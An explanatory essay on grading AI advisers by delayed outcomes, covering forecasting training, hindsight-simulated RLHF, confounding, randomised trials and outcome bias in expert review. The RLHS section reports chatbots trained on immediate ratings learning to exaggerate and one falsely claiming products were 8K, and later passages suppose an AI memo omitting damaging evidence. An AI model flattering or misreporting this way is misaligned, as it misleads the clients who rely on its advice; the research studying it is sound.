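When the model's best guess has a 10% chance of being right, its expected reward for guessing is only 0.01, barely more than the 0 it earns by answering "Unknown" with a probability of zero. After training with this reward, the model answered "Unknown" about 40% of the time.

Chandak and colleagues fixed this by adding one point for a correct guess, which raises the expected reward for the 10% guess from 0.01 to 0.11. The share of "Unknown" answers fell to about 4%. The extra point doesn't depend on q, so the model still earns the most on average by reporting the probability it actually assigns. Rewarding only correct guesses ruined calibration.

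The final model has 8 billion parameters. On 302 new questions it had a better Brier score than OpenAI's GPT OSS 120B, which is 15 times larger. Its calibration also improved on science and general knowledge tests unrelated to forecasting. This is some evidence that training on outcomes improves a model's estimates of its own uncertainty, as well as its estimates of how often events in the news happen.

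### Training the search as well as the forecast

In *Future-as-Label* and the work on open questions, the program chooses what the model reads, but a client's adviser usually has to find the evidence first. *Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026) let a model search the web, open pages and look up economic data during training, with filters meant to block anything from after the cutoff date. It used 2,113 resolved Polymarket questions and rewarded the model with one minus its Brier score.

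Calibration error fell from 0.185 to 0.128. The share of questions on which the model gave a forecast rose from 79% to nearly 100%, and the average number of search attempts fell from 3.8 to 2.25. Each forecast allowed at most three searches, so some of the original attempts must have been useless.

On 265 test questions, the trained model scored 0.254 and Claude Opus 4.5, an older and much more expensive model from Anthropic, scored 0.256. This is weak evidence for Afifi and colleagues' claim that their model beats frontier models. If the difference per question has a standard deviation of 0.15, as in the earlier calculation, confirming a gap of 0.002 would take more than 20,000 questions. Both models did slightly worse than someone who always answers 50%.

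The questions were hard because Afifi and colleagues kept only those with a market price between 10% and 90%. They also hid the price from the models. The market scored 0.189. Hiding the price worsened the leading models' scores by between 0.055 and 0.075, several times the improvement from training. The scores without the price are the relevant ones for a client with an ordinary contract dispute, because no market exists for it.

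Most of the improvement in Ye and colleagues' model came from turning evidence into better probabilities, although the title suggests that the model learned to forecast by learning to search. To measure the effect of search, the researchers collected the articles that the model found before and after training and gave both sets to several models that couldn't search for themselves. The articles found after training improved the Brier score by 0.011 to 0.016. When the original and trained models read identical articles, the trained one did better by 0.058 to 0.060.

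Search still matters, and training can accidentally harm it. After Ye and colleagues trained their model with the method from the work on open questions, it used its tools 8.3 times per forecast instead of 12.4. Its Brier score improved on one test but got worse on the other. They think this happened because that method trains the model on articles already chosen for it.

### Waiting one day

Han and colleagues trained models on events that hadn't happened yet. At eight o'clock each evening, the model searched the web and made forecasts for 500 questions about the next day, such as whether the highest temperature in Dallas would be 84 or 85°F. The system stored every forecast with the searches and reasoning behind it. At half past eight the next evening, it looked up the outcomes, filled in the missing rewards and updated the model.

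They did this for eight days with three small models of between 3 and 8 billion parameters. All three generally became more accurate and better calibrated across most subjects. The models could read prediction markets while searching, so some may have learned to find and copy the market price.

Over five days of observation, an average of 35.65% of the questions had no answer available when the system checked. Han and colleagues discarded these questions and left longer delays to future work. Discarding them is simpler but probably biases the training, because questions about postponed events are among the most likely to be discarded, so the model gets less practice at predicting delays. The same rule would remove slow and difficult cases from a set of lawsuits.

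The system stores 2,000 forecasts a day, four for each of 500 questions, so a two-year lag would also leave it with about 1.5 million forecasts before the first outcome arrived. Storage is cheap, but the model that made the first forecasts would be two years old by then.

Reinforcement learning works best when the model being updated is close to the one that gave the answer. A good reward for an old model's reasoning is less useful for training a new model that would never have reasoned that way. In their artificial test, Bereket and Leskovec updated the model up to ten times on each set of stored forecasts, and calibration didn't suffer. That result may not hold after two years of updates, or after the developer has replaced the model. Having the new model make its own forecast for the old case would avoid the mismatch, but it would bring back the risk of leakage.

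### Learning while the outcome is pending

A lot becomes known during those two years, even without a verdict. Lee and colleagues propose training a model's early forecasts on later ones, made after some of the uncertainty has gone. The later forecast could be a market price or, where no market exists, the model's own forecast after it has read the new evidence.

In the lawsuit, the new evidence could be a preliminary ruling in 2028. Say the company has an 80% chance of winning that ruling. If it does, its chance of winning at trial is 80%, and otherwise it is 30%. In March 2027 the right forecast is therefore

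0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 70%.

A verdict labels a case 1 or 0, and the variance of these labels around 70% is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. A good forecast made just after the ruling labels it 80% or 30%, with chances of 0.8 and 0.2, so the variance is 0.8 × 0.1² + 0.2 × 0.4² = 0.04. With forecasts as labels, the developer needs only about a fifth as many cases to estimate the 70% equally well, and can start a year earlier.

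This works if the later forecasts are right on average. If they are 10 percentage points too high, the expected squared error of an average over n cases is 0.04/n + 0.01, compared with 0.21/n for verdicts. The biased forecasts still give the smaller error when there are fewer than 17 comparable cases, but verdicts are better above that number because averaging more cases doesn't remove the bias. Lee and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from simulations. They recommend market prices for rare kinds of event and outcomes for common ones, and think a later price can sometimes work better than either.

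Xu et al. describe this as trading variance for bias. A market price arrives every day, but it can reflect thin trading or people copying each other. A model trained only on prices would also have trouble beating the market. Lee et al. describe a compromise that counts a forecast as correct if it lies between the market price and a point 15 percentage points closer to the outcome. If the market price was 60% and the event happened, any forecast from 60% to 75% would count, but 100% would not, so the rule also discourages extreme forecasts.

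Training on the model's own later forecasts is riskier. If the model misreads the contract in 2027 and misreads it the same way in 2028, the second forecast will confirm the first. New evidence can correct an early forecast only where the model understands that evidence.

Another option is to reward a model's forecasting process instead of the result. Han and colleagues describe Echo, a system from the company UniPat AI that trains on unresolved questions and grades the process against written criteria. The grade can come immediately, but the original difficulty returns because somebody has to know in advance what good forecasting looks like.

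In a position paper, Lee and colleagues tested the idea of later labels on simulated data, but they did not train a language model on such labels. A convincing test would be to train one copy of a model on interim forecasts and another on final outcomes, then compare them on new questions with long lags.

### Why ratings on the spot reward false hope

Developers often train chatbots on human ratings, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The rater usually judges an answer right after reading it. If the answer is advice, the rating depends partly on how the rater expects things to turn out, and the advice itself shapes that expectation.

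Suppose our company has a 40% chance of winning. An honest memo gives that figure, and the company takes the $400,000 settlement. A flattering memo gives 90%, so the company refuses the settlement and expects 0.9 × $1,000,000 − $100,000 = $800,000 on average. Anyone who rates the two memos by how much the company expects to receive after reading them will prefer the flattering one, although going to trial is worth only $300,000 on average. Training on such ratings teaches the model to exaggerate, even if nobody wants it to.

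Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, propose hindsight feedback, in which the rater sees what happened before giving a rating. Real consequences may take years and can hurt people, so the method simulates them. The chatbot gives advice, a simulated user makes a decision, a simulator generates the result, and then the rater gives a score.

In the example, the company that read the flattering memo would go to trial in the simulator and lose 60% of the time. The company's ratings would then reflect an average of $300,000, compared with $400,000 for the company that read the honest memo, so the flattering memo would no longer have an advantage.

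For this to work, the chatbot's advice may affect the simulated user's decision, as it would in life, but it must not affect how the simulator generates the outcome of that decision. When the simulator is a language model, Liang and colleagues suggest leaving the conversation out of its prompt. If the prompt included the chatbot's claim that the company had a 90% chance of winning, the simulator might produce wins 90% of the time, and training would again reward the chatbot for exaggerating.

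Even an inaccurate simulator can remove the reason to lie, but it can't correct a mistake that it shares with the adviser. If simulated companies like ours win 70% of their trials, a trial will seem worth $600,000, and training will reward the model for advising against the settlement. The model would then give bad advice without being dishonest. Only real verdicts could reveal that the actual chance of winning was 40%.

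Liang and colleagues also prove that if the simulation runs for long enough, ratings come arbitrarily close to those of somebody who sees every consequence. The proof assumes that people give the consequences in each period a fixed fraction of the weight they give those in the period before. If each month counts 90% as much as the one before, everything after the first two years carries about 8% of the total weight. If each month counts 99% as much, it carries about 79%, so a two-year simulation leaves out most of what matters.

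### What 200 people thought before and after

Liang and colleagues tested the idea with chatbots that help people to shop, choose restaurants or pick online courses. In the shopping task, only the chatbot can see the features of the three products. They measured true utility as 0 if the customer buys nothing and −1 if the customer buys a product without the feature they need. If the product has that feature, utility is the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid.

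A larger language model played both the customer and the rater during training. With immediate ratings, the chatbot's ratings rose while true utility fell. In one version, the average rating reached 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while the average utility was −0.71. One chatbot told a customer who wanted an 8K television that two of the products were 8K, when none were. With simulated hindsight, the average rating was only 0.41, but the average utility was 0.18. Utility was still positive, at 0.12, when the small chatbot's own underlying model was the simulator, so the simulator didn't have to be very good, at least for a task this simple.

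They then recruited 200 people online and assigned half to each of two trained chatbots. The participants had to find a product with a certain feature. They asked the chatbot about the options, decided whether to buy, and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the product had the feature. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers could keep the product or return it.

| | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained with simulated hindsight |
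|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the result (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the result (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first row shows why companies could easily miss the problem. The difference of 0.05 could easily be due to chance, so a company that asked customers to rate the chat when it ended would think the two chatbots were equally good. These ratings had no significant correlation with true utility for the chatbot trained on immediate ratings, but they had a significant one for the other chatbot.

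Training on shopping conversations also affected other behavior. On a set of tests for made-up information, the average score rose from 0.44 to 0.50 after training with hindsight and fell to 0.43 after training on immediate ratings.

The study is good evidence that immediate ratings can hide bad advice, but weaker evidence about training on real people's ratings, because the raters in training were language models. The participants also didn't spend their own money or live with the television. They learned the result within minutes, and it was a simple fact about the product. It is much harder to simulate whether refusing a settlement was wise, and Liang and colleagues acknowledge that long chains of consequences may need a more elaborate simulation.

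### Learning from real clients over months

None of these experiments trained a model on what happened over several months to real people who followed its advice. Han and colleagues used real outcomes, but a forecast of the weather in Dallas doesn't affect the outcome. Liang and colleagues trained on advice that changes what people do, but simulated the results. Turtel and colleagues say they are exploring feedback from models already in use, but didn't evaluate it in *Future-as-Label*.

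To train a model this way, a developer would have to keep each conversation, find out whether the client followed the advice and hear from the client again months later. Many clients wouldn't reply, and those who did might be unusually happy or angry, so a model trained on their answers could learn to please the kind of client who replies.

When an AI advises someone over a long period, it is hard to credit early advice for a late outcome. This problem already appears in forecasting. Ye and colleagues gave one version of their model a notebook so that it could carry its findings from one forecast date to the next, and it did slightly worse than the version without one. They suspect that this was because each forecast earned its own reward, so the model got no credit in March for a note that helped it in May. Similarly, a legal adviser's most useful contribution may be telling a company to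 keep certain emails that help it win a case two years later. To reward that advice based on the verdict, the training method would have to pick it out from hundreds of other messages.

A sensible first trial would use advice whose results arrive within weeks, such as how to appeal against a parking fine. The developer could train one model on real results and another on simulated ones, then see which gives better advice to new clients. If the simulated results worked about as well, that would be some reason to use them where real results take years.

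## Separating the advice from luck and circumstances

A developer that trains or grades a model on real clients' results has to know how much of each result came from the advice. If the company in our example had won its lawsuit, it might have won because the case was easy or its trial lawyer was talented, and it might have ignored half of the AI's advice.

Averaging over many unrelated cases reduces the effect of luck, but it doesn't correct for lasting differences between advisers' clients. An adviser who always gets the easy cases will look better however many cases the grader counts. This problem is called confounding, and it occurs when something that varies with the advice causes a difference in outcomes.

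### A better adviser with a worse record

Suppose Dana and Eli each advise companies in 100 lawsuits. Dana is known for rescuing difficult cases, so most of hers are hard.

| | Dana | Eli |
|---|---|---|
| Easy cases | won 18 of 20 (90%) | won 64 of 80 (80%) |
| Hard cases | won 32 of 80 (40%) | won 6 of 20 (30%) |
| All cases | won 50 of 100 (50%) | won 70 of 100 (70%) |
| Same mix of cases | 65% | 55% |

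Dana's clients win more often in easy cases and also in hard ones, but Eli has the better overall record. To compare like with like, we can work out how each adviser would have done with the same mix. The two of them had 100 easy cases and 100 hard ones in total, so we give each kind half the weight:

Dana: 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 40% = 65%

Eli: 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 30% = 55%.

A significance test wouldn't have revealed the mistake. The raw gap of 20 points in Eli's favor is almost three standard errors, so it is statistically significant but in the wrong direction. The corrected gap of 10 points in Dana's favor is only 1.4 standard errors, so 200 cases aren't enough to be confident that Dana is better.

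The correction also needs someone, preferably not Dana, to label the cases as easy or hard before the verdicts. Otherwise, she could label every lost case as hard. The correction only removes differences that somebody recorded. Suppose an AI tells 100 companies to collect all their emails before they sue. The companies that follow the advice win 70% of their cases, and the others win 40%. The advice may have helped, but a company organised enough to follow it probably also writes clearer contracts.

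Research on human lawyers has struggled for decades to separate the lawyer's effect from the client's circumstances. In *Randomized Evaluation in Legal Assistance*, Greiner and Pattanayak (2012) reviewed dozens of studies that compared people who had a lawyer with people who didn't. Lawyers may pick promising clients, and determined clients may be more likely to look for a lawyer. Greiner and Pattanayak judged almost all of these studies untrustworthy, though not necessarily wrong.

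### When AI changes which cases exist

AI advice can also change the mix of cases by bringing new people to court. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) examined more than 4.5 million US federal civil cases. The share in which somebody appeared without a lawyer had long been about 11%, but reached 16.8% in fiscal year 2025. The growth was mostly in types of case that rely on formulaic documents. *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) found a similar rise among people who bring lawsuits without a lawyer, from 11.3% to 16.9%.

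The results of cases filed without lawyers have hardly changed since AI tools became common. According to MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*, judges dismissed about 60% of these cases before and 63% afterwards, while settlements went from roughly 20% to 23%. These figures alone don't establish whether AI helps people in court.

But the new cases may be different from the old ones. Suppose there are now 60 extra cases for every 100 that people would have filed anyway. If judges dismiss 63% of all 160, that is about 101 dismissals. If they dismiss 80% of the extra cases, those account for 48, which leaves 53 dismissals among the original 100, compared with 60 before. AI would then have helped the people who were going to sue anyway. If judges dismiss only 50% of the extra cases, 71 of the original 100 are dismissed, and AI would have made things worse for those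 people. The overall dismissal rate is the same in both scenarios, and one scholar told MLex that nobody has been able to answer whether AI is driving lawsuits that otherwise wouldn't have come to court.

### Offering advice at random

The standard solution is to decide by lottery who gets access to the advice. The two groups will then be alike on average in everything except that access, including things nobody measured, such as how organised people are. Luck can still produce a gap between the groups' outcomes, but the grader can calculate how large that gap is likely to be.

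Greiner and Pattanayak ran a trial with the Harvard Legal Aid Bureau, where law students represent people who can't afford a lawyer. They randomly chose which eligible callers would be offered help in disputes over unemployment benefits. The trial covered 207 cases, according to J-PAL's *Legal Assistance for Unemployment Benefit Claims in the United States*.

The offer had no statistically significant effect on whether people won, and it delayed their cases by about two weeks. The delay probably did some harm, because about a third of the office's clients had been wrongly refused benefits and would eventually have won, and many of them waited longer for money they needed.

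With 207 cases, the margin of error on the difference in win rates is about 13 percentage points either way, so Greiner and Pattanayak concluded only that a large benefit was unlikely.

They could randomise the offer but not the help itself. Nobody can ethically force a person to accept a lawyer or stop someone else from finding one, and probably around 39% of the people who got no offer found help elsewhere. This makes the effect of an offer smaller than the effect of the help. Suppose 90% of people with an offer use a lawyer, compared with 39% of those without one, and a lawyer raises the chance of winning by 20 points. The offer then raises it by only

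(0.90 − 0.39) × 20 ≈ 10 points.

If the effect is half as large, a trial needs about four times as many cases to detect it. A trial of a legal AI would have the same problem if people in the control group used a free chatbot.

Some readers urged Greiner and Pattanayak to compare the people who used a lawyer with those who didn't. They refused, because people who find another lawyer after being turned down probably differ from people who give up. Dividing the 10 points by 0.51 is a better way to recover the 20 points, as long as the offer affects the result only by changing who uses a lawyer. Even then, the estimate applies only to people whose decision to use a lawyer depended on the offer.

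An effect close to zero doesn't prove that the lawyers were bad. In these hearings the judge asks most of the questions, so people may manage well alone. The callers may also have been unusually capable, or their cases simple. Similarly, a trial of access to AI advice measures the effect of making that advice available to particular people in a particular system. Even excellent advice may change nothing if those people would have done the right thing anyway.

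A developer could test the content of advice by giving everyone an adviser and randomly varying what it recommends. If one version of a legal AI suggests settling early and the other suggests waiting for the preliminary ruling, the difference in users' results is evidence about which recommendation works better.

### Cancers that appear after a clear mammogram

Breast cancer screening has produced one of the largest randomised tests of AI by delayed outcome. If a radiologist misses a cancer on a mammogram, a breast X-ray, nobody can tell that day. The cancer may show up before the next screening, in which case doctors call it an interval cancer.

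*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, the Lancet, January 2026) reports the final results of MASAI, a Swedish trial. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or to screening with AI. The AI scored each mammogram for cancer risk from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10 (AusDoc, *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*).

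The researchers then counted the cancers that doctors diagnosed between two screening rounds, or within two years of the last round. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives the size of each group, and Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the number of cancers.

| | With AI | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
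| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Rate per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The ratio of the two rates is 0.88, so women in the AI group had 12% fewer interval cancers.

To see how much of that could be luck, we need the uncertainty in each count. A count of rare, unrelated events typically varies by about its square root. For 82 cancers that is about 9, or 11% of the count, and for 93 it is about 10%. The standard error of the logarithm of the ratio combines the two:

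√(1/82 + 1/93) ≈ 0.1515.

The logarithm of the ratio is −0.129, so its 95% interval is

−0.129 ± 1.96 × 0.1515, or −0.426 to 0.168.

Turning the logarithms back into ratios gives an interval of 0.65 to 1.18, the same one Gommers and colleagues report. The data are therefore compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more.

### Why 105,915 women were too few

Gommers and colleagues set out to show that screening with AI was no worse than standard screening, which they defined as at most 20% more interval cancers. The upper limit of the confidence interval was 1.18, below the 1.20 allowed, so the result met that criterion. But the confidence interval also includes 1, which means no difference (p = 0.41), so the trial doesn't show that AI reduces interval cancers.

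The AI passed narrowly. By the approximate formula, two more interval cancers in the AI group would have raised the upper limit to 1.21, above the 20% margin. With a 15% margin, the AI would have failed on the same data.

The trial had over 100,000 women but only 175 interval cancers, and the standard error depends almost entirely on the number of cancers. Adding healthy women to a study provides very little information about a rare outcome unless some of them later become ill. For a trial of this size to have an 80% chance of detecting a real reduction, the reduction would have to be about 35%.

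If the true reduction is 12%, a trial needs a standard error of about 0.129/2.8 = 0.046 to have an 80% chance of detecting it. That takes nearly 1,900 interval cancers, or about 1.1 million women. The same problem arises when evaluating an AI adviser whose mistakes cause one disaster in a thousand cases, and few developers could follow a million clients for two years.

Some headlines went further than this. Lund University announced "Fewer missed cancer cases", which is true of the women in the trial but may not hold for the next 100,000. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, correctly calls the reduction nonsignificant. The AI group also had fewer of the more dangerous kinds of interval cancer. The largest gap was 43 cases against 59 for a group of mostly more aggressive types, but the same formula gives a confidence interval of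 0.49 to 1.08 for that ratio, which includes 1 (no difference).

A result of "no worse" is still useful, because the AI reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%. Radiologists who specialise in breast screening are scarce, so a health service may want the AI even if it prevents no cancers.

The evidence is stronger that AI helps radiologists find more cancers at the screening itself. With AI, they found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it. Sensitivity, the share of all cancers that screening caught, was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it (p = 0.031). Radiologists wrongly recalled about the same share of healthy women in both groups.

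But extra detections are an early indicator that doesn't closely match the later outcome. Screening with AI found about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, while interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000. So most of the extra cancers probably wouldn't have appeared within two years. Some would have turned up at the next screening or later, and finding them early may save lives. Others might never have caused harm. The expert panel thinks finding the extra cancers was mostly a real benefit, because most were small, invasive tumours that hadn't spread to the lymph nodes. Sensitivity can't show whether the panel is right, because it rises with every extra cancer found, including any harmless ones.

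The trial also evaluated the whole screening process, not just the AI. If a woman got a score of 4 and later developed cancer, the AI may have scored her mammogram too low, or the radiologist may have overlooked something that a second reader would have seen. The totals don't distinguish between these errors.

### The same adviser for strong and weak businesses

Business owners have to decide which of the AI's advice to follow, whereas women in the Swedish trial didn't have to do anything with the AI's output. A trial in Kenya suggests that this choice can matter a lot.

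*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial with 640 owners of small businesses such as poultry farms and fast-food shops. In 2023, about half the owners, chosen at random, got an AI adviser that used OpenAI's GPT-4 and answered questions over WhatsApp. The other owners got business guides, so that both groups received some help. Owners reported their revenue and profits in three surveys before the trial and four in the roughly two months after it began.

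On average, the AI had no detectable effect on a combined measure of revenue and profits. The estimated effect was 0.05 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from −0.06 to 0.16.

The researchers had planned in advance to compare owners whose businesses started out above and below the median. The effect was −0.09 standard deviations for the weaker businesses (interval −0.15 to −0.03) and 0.19 for the stronger ones (interval −0.02 to 0.38). *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, the version later published in Management Science, reports this as a loss of nearly 10% for weaker businesses and a possible gain of over 15% for stronger ones. The evidence of harm is therefore firmer than the evidence of benefit, and there is fairly good evidence that the two groups responded differently.

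The two groups received similar advice. Otis and colleagues report that weaker owners sent a median of nine messages and stronger owners eight, and that the median owner in each group got 15 suggestions. A program used to predict an owner's group from the questions did no better than chance.

Weaker and stronger owners used the advice differently. Among weaker owners without the AI, 41% mentioned discounts or advertising when they described recent changes to their business. Access to the AI raised this share by 12 percentage points. A discount loses money unless it brings in enough new customers. Stronger owners more often described changes that suited their own business. One began renting out gaming accessories in a cybercafé, and another found a way to get power during blackouts.

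*How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest* (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East) attributes the split to stronger owners' ability to tell good advice from bad. That is plausible, but the trial didn't test it directly. The researchers randomised access to the AI, but the owners chose which suggestions to follow. Stronger businesses may also have had more cash or more loyal customers, so the same discount might have worked better for them. Randomly giving some owners only tailored suggestions and others only generic ones would help to separate these explanations.

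For anyone grading advice, the awkward part is that the same adviser can earn a good or a bad grade depending on its clients. Suppose its advice raises results by 15% for strong businesses and lowers them by 10% for weak ones. If 80% of its clients are strong, the average effect is

0.8 × 15% − 0.2 × 10% = +10%.

If only 20% of clients are strong, the average effect is −5%. Random assignment makes the comparison fair within each trial, but it doesn't make trials with different clients comparable. It therefore makes sense to report results separately for types of client that the grader chose in advance, as Otis and colleagues did.

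It also seems wrong to excuse the adviser whenever a client picks the wrong suggestion. The researchers instructed the AI to offer three to five suggestions per question and left the choice to the owner. A good human adviser would ask about profit margins before mentioning a discount. If owners often misuse a certain kind of advice, and the adviser could have foreseen this, the advice is flawed.

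### Later trials

The Kenyan trial used a model from 2023 and followed businesses for about two months, so it doesn't show how a current model would do over a year. *Testing an LLM-Based Intervention Tool in Uganda* (Anderson, 2026) describes a trial that may help. It gives 166 entrepreneurs in Kampala access to an AI mentor for a year and compares them with 166 who don't get it. The trial runs until the end of 2027. If results vary as much as they did in Kenya, the margin of error will be about ±0.15 standard deviations, so the trial could easily miss a modest average effect.

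*Mapping AI into Production*, a working paper, reports a larger effect from an experiment with 515 fast-growing startups. The researchers told some of them how other firms had reorganised their work around AI. Those startups found 44% more uses for AI and earned 1.9 times as much revenue as the others. However, the advice was about using AI and did not come from an AI. The revenue gains were also largest among the most successful tenth of firms, so the average is a poor guide to what a typical firm can expect.

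Randomised trials of AI legal advisers are further behind, and none seems to have reported results by early December 2026. Stanford University's *AI tools aim to help tenants in eviction court* (2026) describes plans to test several tools with the Los Angeles Superior Court. One would ask tenants about their situation and direct them to suitable legal help. Another would help court staff find legal errors before the court rules against tenants who haven't responded.

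More than half of the tenants in Los Angeles County eviction cases in 2023 never filed an answer. A trial of an AI tool that counts only the tenants who follow up on a referral would leave out many of the people the tool is meant to reach, and those who do follow up probably have better prospects anyway. Counting everyone who was offered the referral avoids both problems, although the measured effect will be smaller.

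## Expert review of advice after the event

A randomised trial can show whether advice helped on average, but rarely whether a particular piece of advice was sound. Experts can instead review the case and judge the advice by what the adviser knew at the time. In our lawsuit, a panel of litigators could read the file as it stood in March 2027 and decide whether 70% was a reasonable estimate and whether refusing $400,000 made sense.

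An expert review doesn't need a control group or hundreds of cases. Reviewers can also give credit for good advice that turned out badly, but only if they can ignore the outcome, which most people find very hard.

### The same decision with a different ending

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, gave 20 students short descriptions of medical decisions. In one, a 55-year-old man had chest pain that kept him from working. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from it. His physician decided to go ahead. The students rated the quality of the thinking from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). Their average rating was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died.

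The students knew everything relevant that the physician had known, so the death gave them no new evidence about the decision. Baron and Hershey call this effect outcome bias. It also appeared when people judged a man who turned down a guaranteed $200 for an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, they rated his decision 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost, though they knew a fair roulette wheel had determined the result.

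People can show the bias while believing they have avoided it. Baron and Hershey asked eight of the students whether outcomes should count, and seven said no. Four of the eight thought they had ignored the outcomes, but all four had given higher ratings to decisions that turned out well.

Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the bypass example with 692 people, each of whom saw only one ending. On average, they rated the physician's decision 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a death, a gap of about 1.1 standard deviations. Most participants thought outcomes should count, so part of this gap may reflect a different idea of what makes a decision good. Among people who said outcomes shouldn't count, the gap was still 0.64 standard deviations.

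Experts show the bias too. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, asked 112 anaesthetists to review 21 cases in which a patient had been harmed. The study also used a second version of each case that differed only in whether the injury was temporary or permanent. Changing a temporary injury to a permanent one lowered the share of ratings of care as appropriate by 31 percentage points, and the opposite change raised it by 28 points.

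In *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation* (van Sassen, Mamede and colleagues, 2025), 62 doctors who supervise trainees graded identical diagnostic reasoning paired with good or bad outcomes. In one case, the trainee treated a breathless patient for pneumonia without considering a blood clot in the lung. On a scale where 6 is the lowest passing grade, the average grade was 6.26 when the patients recovered and 5.25 when the trainee's diagnosis turned out to be wrong. About 97% of the supervisors' comments were about the reasoning, so a trainee who read them would have had little reason to suspect that the outcome had lowered the grade.

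The bias may be weaker when there is little to criticise. In *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit bias*, 191 emergency doctors and general practitioners rated four cases, and gave three of them lower ratings when the outcome was bad. The exception was a headache case that the researchers had written as an example of excellent care, but a single case is weak evidence.

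Reviewers may also overestimate how foreseeable the outcome was, which psychologists call hindsight bias. Blank, Diedenhofen and Musch report in *Looking back on the London Olympics* that hindsight bias and outcome bias are independent. Correcting a reviewer's estimate of the odds may therefore not remove outcome bias.

Outcome bias can bring back the confounding that a review is meant to avoid. Suppose two legal advisers always give sound advice, and reviewers approve of it 90% of the time after a win and 60% after a loss. The first adviser's clients win 70% of their trials. The second's win only 40%, because they have weaker cases and get such low settlement offers that going to trial is still the right choice. The approval rates are then

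first adviser: 0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 60% = 81%

second adviser: 0.4 × 90% + 0.6 × 60% = 72%.

The reviewers would rank the first adviser higher just for having clients with stronger cases.

### Hiding the outcome from reviewers

The obvious remedy is to remove the outcome from the file, but reviewers also need to see cases that went well. Otherwise they will guess that every case they receive is a failure. Baron and Hershey point out that people don't usually set up commissions of inquiry into policies that turn out well.

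Hiding the outcome deprives reviewers of useful evidence when the adviser knew things that they don't. Baron and Hershey think outcomes are most useful in that situation, especially if the adviser has a reason to mislead the reviewers. An AI that writes its own memo chooses which evidence to mention. If it leaves out an email that badly weakens the company's case, reviewers who read only the memo may find the case convincing. Learning that the company lost at trial would give them a reason to search the rest of the file.

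As a compromise, reviewers could grade the advice twice. They would first grade it without knowing the outcome, then learn the outcome and change the grade only if they can name something the adviser knew or should have found. The order matters because when van Sassen and colleagues asked supervisors to grade each trainee again after writing their comments, the outcome affected the second grades no less than the first.

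### Fewer errors on paper in Nairobi

Blinded reviews have produced some of the most encouraging results for AI advice in medicine. Penda Health runs clinics in Nairobi where most patients see clinical officers, who have less training than physicians. Its tool, AI Consult, uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check clinicians' notes as they write them. It shows a green, yellow or red signal, and the clinician must acknowledge a red one before continuing.

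In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) studied 39,849 visits after Penda gave the tool to about half of its clinicians, chosen at random. A panel of 108 physicians read the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool or that the study was about AI. The notes didn't include how the patients did afterwards.

| Part of the visit | Reduction in errors with AI | 95% interval |
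|---|---|---|
| Medical history and examination | 32% | 22% to 41% |
| Tests | 10% | 1% to 19% |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 7% to 24% |
| Treatment | 13% | 7% to 18% |

The share of visits with a treatment error fell from roughly 57% to 49%. There was one fewer visit with a treatment error for every 14 visits.

The physicians often disagreed with each other. When two of them rated the same visit, their agreement on whether it contained an error had a kappa between 0.22 and 0.29, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If half of all visits contained an error, a kappa of 0.22 would mean that two physicians agreed about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if they had guessed. Random disagreement like this mostly averages out over thousands of visits, so the groups can still be compared. But it makes expert review less reliable for judging a single case, which is one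 of the main reasons to use it.

Korom and colleagues also had two OpenAI models rate the visits. The models' ratings matched the physicians' slightly more often than the physicians' ratings matched each other. They mostly showed larger benefits, including reductions in treatment errors of 19% and 22%. But OpenAI also made the model behind AI Consult, so the raters and the tool may have applied similar standards for a good note. OpenAI funded the study, and some of its staff helped write it.

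The patients' own reports were less impressive. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. The difference wasn't statistically significant, and only about 39% of patients answered the follow-up call.

### A trial with better notes and similar recoveries

A later trial at Penda's clinics was designed to measure patient outcomes. For *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult between April and July 2025. The main analysis covered 9,347 patients.

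A panel of six Kenyan family physicians reviewed the notes from 2,000 visits. The physicians didn't know whether the clinician had used AI, according to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. With AI, the odds of a better rating were about 1.7 times as high for the diagnosis, for the treatment plan and for the completeness of the note.

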